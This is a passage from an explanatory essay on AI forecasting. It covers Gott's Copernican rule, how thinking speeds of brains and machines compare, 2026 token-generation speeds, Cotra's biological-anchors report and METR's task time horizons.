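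deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answered that, by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. They did, and many would have been right. Britain was in the middle of the Industrial Revolution in the 1810s, and deBoer himself argues that life changed far more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since.

He illustrates the slowdown with two time travellers, one going from 1910 to 1960 and the other from 1960 to 2010. The first finds plumbing, electricity, cars and antibiotics, while the second finds better versions of things that already existed. Infant mortality in the United States fell from about 15% to 2.6% in the first half-century, and from 2.6% to 0.6% in the second. The size of the slowdown again depends on the choice of scale. The first drop was six times as large as the second in percentage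 points, but the rate fell about sixfold in the first period and more than fourfold in the second.

The slowdown is evidence against expecting growth to accelerate by itself, however one divides up history. But it also undermines the calendar argument. If most of the great advances came between about 1830 and 1970, as deBoer believes, they fell within less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years, so important changes are not spread evenly over time.

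### Is the calendar a human clock?

deBoer writes that he is interested in "human terms and a human timeline", not in the time of cosmology. The year itself isn't human-centred, since it is just how long the Earth takes to go round the Sun. Counting years works well for asteroids and anything else that doesn't depend on someone's thinking.

When applied to discoveries, deBoer's method gives every century the same number of chances, which makes sense only if every century contains about the same amount of thought. A society of minds that ran a thousand times as fast as people would do a thousand years of thinking in each calendar year, but the method would count it as one. His argument therefore assumes the steady pace that fast forecasts dispute.

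Counting people has a similar flaw, because a million artificial researchers would add nothing to the total. Measuring progress instead treats human and machine work alike, but a forecaster must know how fast progress will go to convert it into a date.

A more detailed 2021 forecast by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treated each calendar year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can. The central estimate was a 4% chance of success by 2036. Counting years of researchers' work or the computing power used, instead of calendar years, raised such estimates by a factor of two to four. That is much less than the 450-fold gap between deBoer's 0.03% and Alexander's 15%, partly because the calculation leaves out prehistory.

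### Gott's rule

Alexander had trouble applying his method to the end of the world. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who had ever lived would be there to see it, so being among them would not be a wild coincidence. But 7% isn't the chance that the world will end in the lifetime of people alive today, because humanity may have millions of years left. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had already proposed a rule for forecasting how much longer something will last from its age.

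The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, retells how Gott thought of his Copernican argument. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Since nothing was special about the timing of his trip, he reasoned that it had an even chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall would then last at least another two years and eight months, if three quarters of its life had passed, and at most another 24 years, if only a quarter had. It came down 20 years later, within those limits.

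The general form of the rule is:

P(future duration ≥ Y × present age) = 1 / (1 + Y)

Under Gott's Copernican rule, there is an even chance that something will last at least as long again as it already has. With 95% confidence, its future duration will be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which uses it to estimate a total lifespan of between 0.2 and 8 million years for the human species.

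Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of the Copernican rule. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the rule's 95% limits. The rule was also right about how much longer 295 of 312 world leaders would stay in office, a success rate of 94.55%.

These results are impressive, but they depend on very wide ranges, in which the upper limit is always 1,521 times the lower one. In 1993, for example, Gott predicted that Canada would last between three and 4,914 more years.

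### Where the rule fails

Caves objects that the rule ignores everything except age. He imagines a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. The rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

Caves also offered Gott bets against the rule. In 1999 he listed the 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. According to the rule, Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall, but he declined. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died by then, so Caves would have won $6,000.

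Gott answered that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24, but not to the oldest dogs, which are "special by definition". He had made a similar exception for weddings, since guests attend in order to see a marriage begin.

Caves agrees about the random dog and thinks this gives the problem away. In any large group of dogs, about half will be in the first half of their lives. That is true but useless for predicting the life of a particular dog, because once someone knows its age, the forecast depends on how long dogs live:

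P(future duration ≥ Y × age, given the age) = S((1 + Y) × age) / S(age)

Here S(t) is the share of such things that last at least time t. The chance that a 12-year-old dog will reach 24 is the share of dogs that live to 24 divided by the share that live to 12, and this ratio is close to zero. The formula agrees with Gott's rule only if S halves every time t doubles, whether t is a minute or a million years. Caves therefore recommends the rule only for things with no identifiable timescale.

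Gott accepts that other information can improve a forecast. In May 1993, when Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. A calculation that used the constitution and the records of earlier presidents narrowed this range to between 226 and 2,796 more days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the forecast.

The rule can support either side when applied to AI. AI research began in 1956, so in 2026 the rule gives an even chance that a machine better than people at every task is at least 70 years away. But if the forecaster counts computing power instead of years, and the amount used for AI doubles every year, developers would use about as much in the next year as in all previous years combined. The rule would then give an even chance that the machine arrives within a year. Neither answer is very useful, because AI does have identifiable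 timescales, such as how quickly computing power grows.

### Conscious aliens and doubtful robots

The principle works better on a question about what other minds are like. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, consider aliens that pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate at about the human level. They assume that such beings have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They argue that if humans were the only conscious ones, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. So if an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us, we should presume that it is conscious.

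This step needs more than the Copernican principle, because if one such species in ten were conscious, humans would not have to be very lucky to be among them. Schwitzgebel and Pober add that consciousness should not be distributed arbitrarily. If some species have it and others don't, the ones without it should differ in some striking way, such as being unable to learn flexibly. The presumption stands until someone finds such a difference.

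They also limit what the principle applies to. The property has to matter, or the principle would imply that boulders should have ten fingers because humans do. The comparison must also be with things not already known to differ from humans. Humans are known to be unusual among things that contain carbon, which include lumps of coal, so the principle doesn't justify presuming that coal is conscious.

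deBoer's argument breaks this last restriction. Historians already know that centuries differ enormously in population, output and weapons, so there is no reason to treat the present one as a random draw from 3,000 similar ones. One of his readers compared the argument to quoting the low rate of plane crashes to passengers who have just seen a wing come off.

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't automatically extend the presumption to robots, even ones that behave just like the aliens, because of how people make robots. A person who says hello normally intends to greet someone. A toy says hello because its designers knew that children would recognise the word, which explains the behaviour without assuming that the toy intends anything.

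They argue that language models are similar, though much more complicated. Developers first train a model to match text that people have written. If people had written different text, the model would produce different text, even if the rest of the world were the same. So a model that talks as if it were conscious gives much weaker evidence of consciousness than an alien that does.

This doesn't show that the model isn't conscious, because a mimic can have the trait it imitates. Schwitzgebel and Pober also note that later training rewards models for correct answers and reaching goals, which makes them less like pure mimics. Their argument would not apply to a system that learned mainly by interacting directly with the world.

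Forecasters need similar care with evidence about pace. A chatbot that estimates two weeks for a programming job may only be reproducing the kind of estimate that human programmers write, so its answer is poor evidence of how long a machine would need.

### No speed and no date

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Tao spoke of "a cognitive version of the Copernican revolution". He said that scientific progress often requires deleting an assumption rather than adding a theory. For example, belief in a motionless Earth lasted so long partly because people thought objects naturally stay at rest. Similarly, he said, people used to put human intelligence at the centre and are now finding very different types of intelligence with different strengths and weaknesses.

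Tao didn't infer from this that machines would make science much faster. He thinks AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the bottleneck is now checking them, which scientists don't yet know how to do on that scale.

The Copernican principle doesn't give sceptics a date either. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes a bet that deBoer offered Alexander in 2026 that the economy would remain basically "normal" through February 2029. The bet uses measures such as unemployment, output and wages, so it is much easier to check than a claim about the most important period in history. But the principle gives no reason to choose 2029 rather than 2039, so deBoer has to rely on his beliefs about AI and the economy.

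The Copernican principle justifies rejecting both the argument that machines will need decades because people did and the argument that the great transition must be near because we are here to see it. A forecaster who rejects both still has to find out how fast machines think and how long their work takes.

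## How fast brains and machines think

A typical processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, while few neurons fire more than 200 times a second. Many claims about how fast machines could think rest on the ratio of these figures, which is ten million. But a neuron does far more between firings than a processor does in one cycle, and neither a firing nor a cycle is a thought. A useful comparison has to count something that both brains and machines do, such as choosing the next word or finishing a task.

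### What a brain does in a second

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The fastest neurons can fire about a thousand times a second, but normal rates are much lower. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put the average rate in the mammalian cortex, the outer layer of the brain, at a few spikes a second. Even the cells that carry signals out of the eye average only about 50 a second under strong stimulation.

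Spikes also travel slowly. They move along the fastest nerve fibres at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and along the thinnest at about one metre a second. At the slower speed, a signal takes a tenth of a second to cross ten centimetres of brain.

A neuron rarely fires in response to a single incoming spike. It adds up signals from a thousand or more other neurons, which takes several milliseconds. A person can recognise a face and start to say the name within a second. If each step takes about ten milliseconds, the brain must do this in about a hundred steps that depend on one another. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in 1982, and it became known as the hundred-step rule.

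Reaction times show the same slowness in behavior. People need about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer if they have to choose between buttons. Each doubling of the number of choices adds roughly the same delay. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* attributes such delays to how little information neurons' firing rates can carry. A neuron that signals by firing faster or slower can't do so instantly, because a rate takes time to measure.

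### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measured speed over whole tasks instead. Their unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit. In one competition, the speedcuber Tommy Cherry studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

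The figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister list a dozen activities, with rates ranging from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They list speech at 39, but the method they use for typing would give only 13 for narrated English. The estimate for speech depends heavily on how predictable the analyst assumes the next word is.

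These rates are tiny compared with what the nervous system can carry. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10, as much as the whole person. Much of the gap exists because people follow one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that having a thousand thoughts in parallel would narrow the gap, and that almost nothing is known about why people can't.

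Critics mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. In a New York Times article by Zimmer (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei says that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a vastly higher rate. But he finds the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants, also accepts that there is a bottleneck, and in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he puts it at less than 50 bits a second.

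In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains that the estimate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube has to coordinate fingers, grip and touch, but only the choice of turn counts. Jiang leaves open whether the brain forms plans faster than the body can express them, but doubts that it does so orders of magnitude faster, since brains evolved to control bodies.

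Sauerbrei's objection would matter a great deal when comparing people with robots, but it matters less when comparing a scientist with a language model, because both do most of their work by choosing words, symbols and experiments.

### Why clock speed misleads

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) calculated how quickly a language model could produce text on the chips of the time. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose clocks tick about once a nanosecond. Every useful part of a model's work takes more than one tick. On Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, just fetching a number from the nearest memory took about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest took 200 to 350.

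A language model's work consists mainly of matrix multiplications, in which the chip combines numbers that represent the text with a large grid of stored numbers, the model's weights. The A100 needed at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication at all. One large enough to use the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds. A typical model had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen in order:

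100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

The model must generate tokens one at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. An A100 runs through about 28 million clock cycles per token.

Erdil then considered the brain, which by one estimate does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as the H100, Nvidia's newest AI chip at the time. A leading model used between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so the brain's capacity would be enough for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

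The calculation for GPUs was sound, but the comparison with the brain confuses throughput with serial speed. The brain does its 10¹⁵ operations in parallel. At a hundred steps a second, it would need two seconds to do 200 multiplications in sequence. It could produce thousands of tokens a second only by working on thousands of separate texts, each growing by one token every two seconds.

The hundred-step rule allows a fairer comparison. A layer of a language model resembles a step in the brain, because in both, many units add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. A GPU that takes 100 microseconds per multiplication completes 10,000 such steps a second, compared with the brain's hundred. By this measure, the machine is 100 times faster than the brain instead of ten million times faster.

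The figure of 50 tokens a second also assumed efficient use of the chip. If each multiplication took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the 200 needed for each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. Reaching that speed would mean dividing the work among many chips and leaving most of their capacity idle, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to send data between them.

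Readers of Erdil's essay disagreed about how much faster machines already were than people. One claimed that AI does every task it can do at all "far far faster" than humans. Someone replied that the size of the advantage varies enormously. They estimated that a model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words a second, while a person typing quickly writes perhaps one, a factor of 20. For multiplying large numbers, the factor is ten billion or more. The estimate of 20 words is somewhat low, because 50 tokens is closer to 37 words.

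The discussion also produced an example of machines matching people in quality but not in speed. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time to play like the best humans. Such cases are easy to overlook because few people count a task as automated until a machine does it quickly enough to be useful.

### Token speeds in 2026

Leading models in 2026 still produce about 50 tokens a second in standard service. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists 62.2 tokens a second for *Claude Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic released in September. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, it lists 54 on one page and 45 on another. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. That model also has a fast mode, which is about 2.5 times as fast.

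Machines can run faster than these figures. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that produces up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. It is the same model running on chips made by Cerebras. The standard speed therefore depends on the hardware that providers use and how they share it among customers.

Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that a GPU's time goes to repeatedly fetching the model's weights from separate memory as it produces tokens. If a model uses 50 gigabytes of weights for each token, for example, and a chip can read 3,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can produce at most 60 tokens a second for one user, however quickly it does the arithmetic. Cerebras keeps the weights beside the circuits that use them, on chips the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes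 of memory each. Large models are spread across several wafers.

Smaller models can be even faster. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, reports speeds of more than 2,000 tokens a second for two of them. AI := Driven (2026) gives 17,000 tokens a second for a chip from the start-up Taalas that has one small model built permanently into its circuits. In the table, a person speaking at 160 words a minute produces the equivalent of about 3.6 tokens a second.

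| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Compared with human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard service | 62 | 17 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode on Cerebras | up to 750 | 210 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras CS-4 | 2,100 to 2,500 | 590 to 700 times |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq LPX | up to 3,431 | 965 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 4,800 times |

Most of the higher figures come from companies that market their products as fast, and independent tests can find lower speeds. The company Inception advertised 1,009 tokens a second for its model Mercury 2, but AI := Driven notes that Artificial Analysis measured about 655.

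Very large models may be fast too, although the table might suggest that only small ones can be. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a Cerebras post, describes a model with three trillion weights running at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second on 59 wafers. Passing data from one wafer to the next takes two microseconds, so the whole chain adds only about a tenth of a millisecond to each token. If the figures are right, a model this large can reach such speeds when someone pays for enough hardware.

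The comparison is similar in bits per second, the unit Zheng and Meister use. At one bit per character, 750 tokens a second is about 2,800 bits a second, compared with 10 for an expert typist. They predicted that machines would think at "kilobits/s", and by this measure some now do.

Both comparisons probably overstate how fast machines think, because a token isn't a fixed amount of thought. Models often write out long chains of reasoning where a person would see the answer at once or think without words. But a model reads much faster than it writes, because it has all the words of a document from the start and can process many of them together.

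### Dedicated circuits and the speed of light

An engineer who works on AI chips argued in reply to Erdil that hardware could in principle run models about a million times as fast as the brain. A GPU reuses the same few hundred thousand multipliers for different parts of a model. The engineer imagined giving every connection in the network its own multiplier, so that computing a whole layer would take only a few clock cycles.

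The engineer tested the idea on the example of a person who reacts to something in 300 milliseconds. Sending the command to a limb takes about 100 milliseconds. If the brain takes a thousand steps a second, ten times as many as the hundred-step rule allows, it can take fewer than 200 steps in the remaining time. A machine a million times as fast would have 300 nanoseconds to react. Light crosses a metre of cable in about three nanoseconds, which leaves about 1.5 nanoseconds for each step. If a step took ten clock ticks, the circuits would have to run at between six and seven gigahertz, slightly faster than the fastest desktop processors.

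The engineer calculated that, for a model with 175 billion connections, the size of GPT-3, the design would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 contains. The engineer thought nobody was likely to build it, because the same silicon would make more money in slower chips shared by many users. The Taalas chip shows that hardware built for a single model can be very fast, but it runs a much smaller model, and its speed advantage is far less than a millionfold.

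Another objection was that the speed of light limits how fast a large chip can run. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for a brain-scale system, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock could synchronise the whole chip at no more than about 300,000 ticks a second, only 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of small chips, each with its own fast clock, and connect them with optical fibre. Local work would then be fast, but any step that needed a result from a distant chip would still have to wait for it.

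The physicist Frank Wilczek expects minds that are both fast and coherent to stay small, because of the limit set by the speed of light. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar exploration, quotes his example of a computer running at 10 gigahertz. Light travels only three centimetres between its ticks, so parts that need up-to-date information from each other at every tick can't be much further apart.

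The brain has a similar constraint at a lower speed. A signal moving at ten metres a second covers ten centimetres in a ten-millisecond step, roughly the width of a brain. If signals travelled at the speed of light, a machine 300 metres across could take up to a million steps a second, each involving the whole machine. That is 10,000 times the brain's rate under the hundred-step rule.

Current models are far from this limit. Light travels 400 kilometres in the time a model running at 750 tokens a second takes to produce one token. The limit matters mainly for forecasts in which a very large mind runs a million times as fast as a person.

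### Why an efficient brain can still be slow

Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computations, which would leave plenty of room for better machines. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both brains and GPUs, disagrees. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on about 10 watts:

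10 watts ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10⁻¹³ joules per operation

A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules for each operation. Cannell argues that an ordinary computer, which erases information as it works, could not do the same job reliably with so little energy. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might need less energy but would probably have to be much larger or use exotic materials.

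Cannell's argument relies on a Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which one quality can improve only if another gets worse. A larger wing, for example, gives an aircraft more lift but also more drag. He thinks the brain is close to such a frontier, and says that biological cells give up speed to save energy.

If Cannell is right, it would be hard to build a machine that uses less energy per thought than the brain, but machines could still easily think faster. On Erdil's figures, an H100 does about as many operations a second as a brain but draws 700 watts instead of 20, which makes it 35 times less efficient. Yet chips of this kind can get through the successive steps of a network about a hundred times as fast as a brain can. Cannell's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI could suddenly do vastly more thinking on the same power, but it doesn't show that machines must think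 at human speed.

Cannell has a stronger argument about the tradeoff between speed and parallelism. Yudkowsky claims that a builder who can run a billion operations a second in sequence, instead of a hundred, should need fewer operations in total to produce general intelligence. Cannell replies that a chip with nearly 100 billion transistors wastes almost all of them if it carries out one instruction at a time, because it could do tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of simple operations in parallel in the same clock cycle. Modern AI advanced by using this parallel capacity, with networks that are wide and fairly shallow. Anyone who wants a very fast mind has to give up some of that capacity, which could otherwise run a larger model or more copies.

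### Many copies or one fast copy

Providers usually choose more copies. Once a GPU has fetched a set of weights, it can use them for many requests at once. In Erdil's example, a system that handles 100 requests together would produce 5,000 tokens a second in total, but each user would still see only 50.

Even companies that specialise in speed work on throughput. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system in which GPUs read the user's prompt and wafer-sized chips write the answer. It produces five times as many tokens per megawatt as before, at the same speed for each user, so the same power supply can run many more artificial researchers without making each one think faster.

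In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his earlier estimate that he expects millions of copies of an AI to run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and adds that projected computing clusters would be large enough for this by about 2027. He also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. Although he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, he assumes that this country takes only ten cognitive actions for each one a human takes.

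At ten times human speed, 50 million copies could do as much thinking as 500 million people, but a line of thought that would take one person ten years would still take a copy one year.

Standard models already produce words at speeds within Amodei's range. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 14 times as fast as a narrator speaks and 44 times as fast as the average typist in a large Finnish study, who typed 51 words a minute according to Zimmer. Ultrafast mode, at 210 times the speed of speech, is well above the range. Amodei adds that the physical world or other software may slow the copies down, and timings of whole tasks show this effect.

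### From tokens to finished tasks

Er reports that Ultrafast mode finished a set of professional tasks, such as writing legal briefs and building financial models, 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. It produced tokens up to 14 times as fast. If the full 14-fold gain applied throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that producing tokens took about 88% of the original time. The rest probably went to work such as running programs and opening files. If that work took as long as before, even an infinitely fast model would finish the tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard version.

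How long a model takes also depends on how much it thinks. In tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra takes about 19 minutes per task at maximum effort and about 9 minutes at the next setting down. It generates tokens at nearly the same speed at both settings but produces twice as many at maximum effort, which raises its score from 55 to 57. Nineteen minutes at 45 tokens a second comes to about 39,000 words, which would take the average typist nearly 13 hours to type. A person might finish the same task sooner than that, because few people would write so much while doing it.

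Models can also finish a task sooner without producing tokens faster. OpenAI estimates that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. The standard versions of both models produce around 50 tokens a second, so most of the time saved must have come from taking fewer or shorter steps.

Tasks that are almost all thinking go much faster. Cerebras ran Ultrafast mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that usually only people with doctorates can answer. According to Er, it finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds a question. In computer use, by contrast, a model has to read the screen, choose an action and wait for the program to respond, often many times.

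| Kind of speed | People | Machines in 2026 | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component speed | Up to about 200 spikes a second for most neurons | 1 to 2 billion ticks a second | 5 to 10 million times |
| Serial thinking speed, in network steps | About 100 a second | About 10,000 a second at 50 tokens a second | About 100 times |
| Serial thinking speed, in words | 2.7 a second in speech | 37 a second at 50 tokens a second, 560 in Ultrafast mode | 14 to 210 times |
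| Time to finish a task | Varies with the task | 16 seconds for an exam question, 40 minutes for a computer task | No single figure: depends on the thinking and waiting involved |

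## Human yardsticks in AI forecasts

To predict what a machine will be able to do, forecasters need a measure of its ability, not just its speed, and they have mostly based that measure on people. Some compare computers with the brain, and others rate an AI by how long its tasks take a skilled person. Survey respondents estimate when machines will reach "human level".

### Computers measured in brains

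In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that computers would match the human mind by about 2010. He estimated how much computing the retina does, because scientists understood it better than other parts of the brain, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. This gave 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second. He then extended a graph of computing power to see when the best supercomputers would reach that figure.

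Computers capable of 10¹³ operations a second arrived earlier than forecast, but human-level AI had not appeared by 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay in which Yudkowsky imagines arguing with Moravec, dates the computers' arrival to 2008, although Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed that speed in 2002.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only of the first. He could use an estimate of the brain's computing power in place of the other two only if engineers in 2010 could use computing power about as well as evolution did.

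Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", tried to fill these gaps. It forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took the brain to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and allowed a comparable AI ten times as much, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. She assumed about ten operations a second for each parameter, or weight, and used results from earlier models to estimate the cost of training:

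10¹⁶ operations per second ÷ 10 per parameter = 10¹⁵ parameters

Training cost = H × 10³⁰ operations

H depends on how long the model has to wait to learn whether it did well. A darts player finds out at once, while someone who plants an orchard waits for years. Cotra considered waits of minutes, hours and years, for which training would take 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations respectively.

She also tried anchors that skip these steps. One counts the computing that a brain does while a person grows up, and another counts the computing in all the nervous systems that have ever evolved:

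One lifetime: 10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

All of evolution: 10⁵ operations per second × 10²⁰ animals × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

The evolution anchor treats every animal as a nematode, since other animals hardly affect the total. Another anchor, based on the size of the human genome, gives about 10³³.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than a hundred times the world's yearly output. Cotra projected how fast prices would fall, budgets grow and algorithms improve, and worked out when a developer could afford the computation each anchor required. Her weighted average gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

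### Do machines need what brains need?

Yudkowsky objects that machines need not use resources the way brains do. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be absurd to forecast that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks forecasts based on counting operations have the same flaw. Running a spreadsheet on processors as slow as neurons might take a billion of them in parallel, but that wouldn't show that spreadsheets need that much computing. Neurons are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes far more of them than it takes transistors.

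A character in Yudkowsky's essay replies that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so perhaps nothing would work except simulating it down to the neurotransmitters, which would take far more computing than Moravec supposed. Yudkowsky finds this argument far-fetched, and language models have since gained many human abilities without simulating brain chemistry.

A more modest version of the reply is much better. The brain shows that roughly this much computing, arranged in the right way, is enough for human ability, and no other working example provides a figure. Forecasters who reject that figure have to get one from somewhere else or give no date. But the brain's figure is only a rough guide to what a quite different design would need.

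### Which numbers turned out wrong

Scott Alexander looked back at the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), relying on a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with data from the research group Epoch. Cotra's forecasts of how fast spending would grow and prices would fall were close, although she left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200% a year.

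Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this number. It came mainly from a study of image-recognition programs, which needed 44 times less computing to reach the same accuracy after seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She used a lower rate because she thought researchers could improve performance on narrow, well-defined tasks more easily than they could improve a general AI. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where people haven't yet made the easy improvements, and even 70% would have been much too low.

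Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently algorithms use it, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The table shows when effective compute would reach the anchors at each rate, starting from the 10²³ operations OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

| Anchor | Operations needed | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
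| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 2022 | 2021 |
| Brain-sized model, feedback in minutes | 10³⁰ | 2033 | 2027 |
| Brain-sized model, feedback in hours | 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized model, feedback in years | 10³⁶ | 2043 | 2033 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates are based on the assumption that growth stays constant. Cotra expected spending growth to slow, which is one reason her median was later than most dates in the middle column.

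Alexander says the choice among waits of minutes, hours and years mattered little compared with the growth rate, but the table only partly supports him. Correcting the growth rate brings the middle anchor forward by eight years, but at the rate Cotra expected, changing the wait from minutes to years moves the date by ten years. The choice had little effect on her final answer because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out.

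Crox also put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which had given 2043, and got 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but that is a weak test because it compares one forecast with others. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher. It argues that estimating the computing needed was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

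Cotra's clearest error, which had little to do with the brain, was to assume that researchers would improve algorithms at about the pace of one earlier field. They improved them much faster. She has since moved her forecast much earlier than the 2050s. In November 2026, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounded.

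### Tasks measured in human hours

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do instead of from the brain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI succeeds at half the time.

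METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × d))

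Here d is the number of doublings between the task's human time and the agent's horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a k of 0.7. A three-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the agent should succeed about 80% of the time.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different models on one scale. Ordinary tests can't do this, because a test easy enough for GPT-2 is trivial for a recent model, and GPT-2 would score zero on a test that challenges a recent model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's paper, adds that models reach top scores on new tests more and more quickly.

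| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

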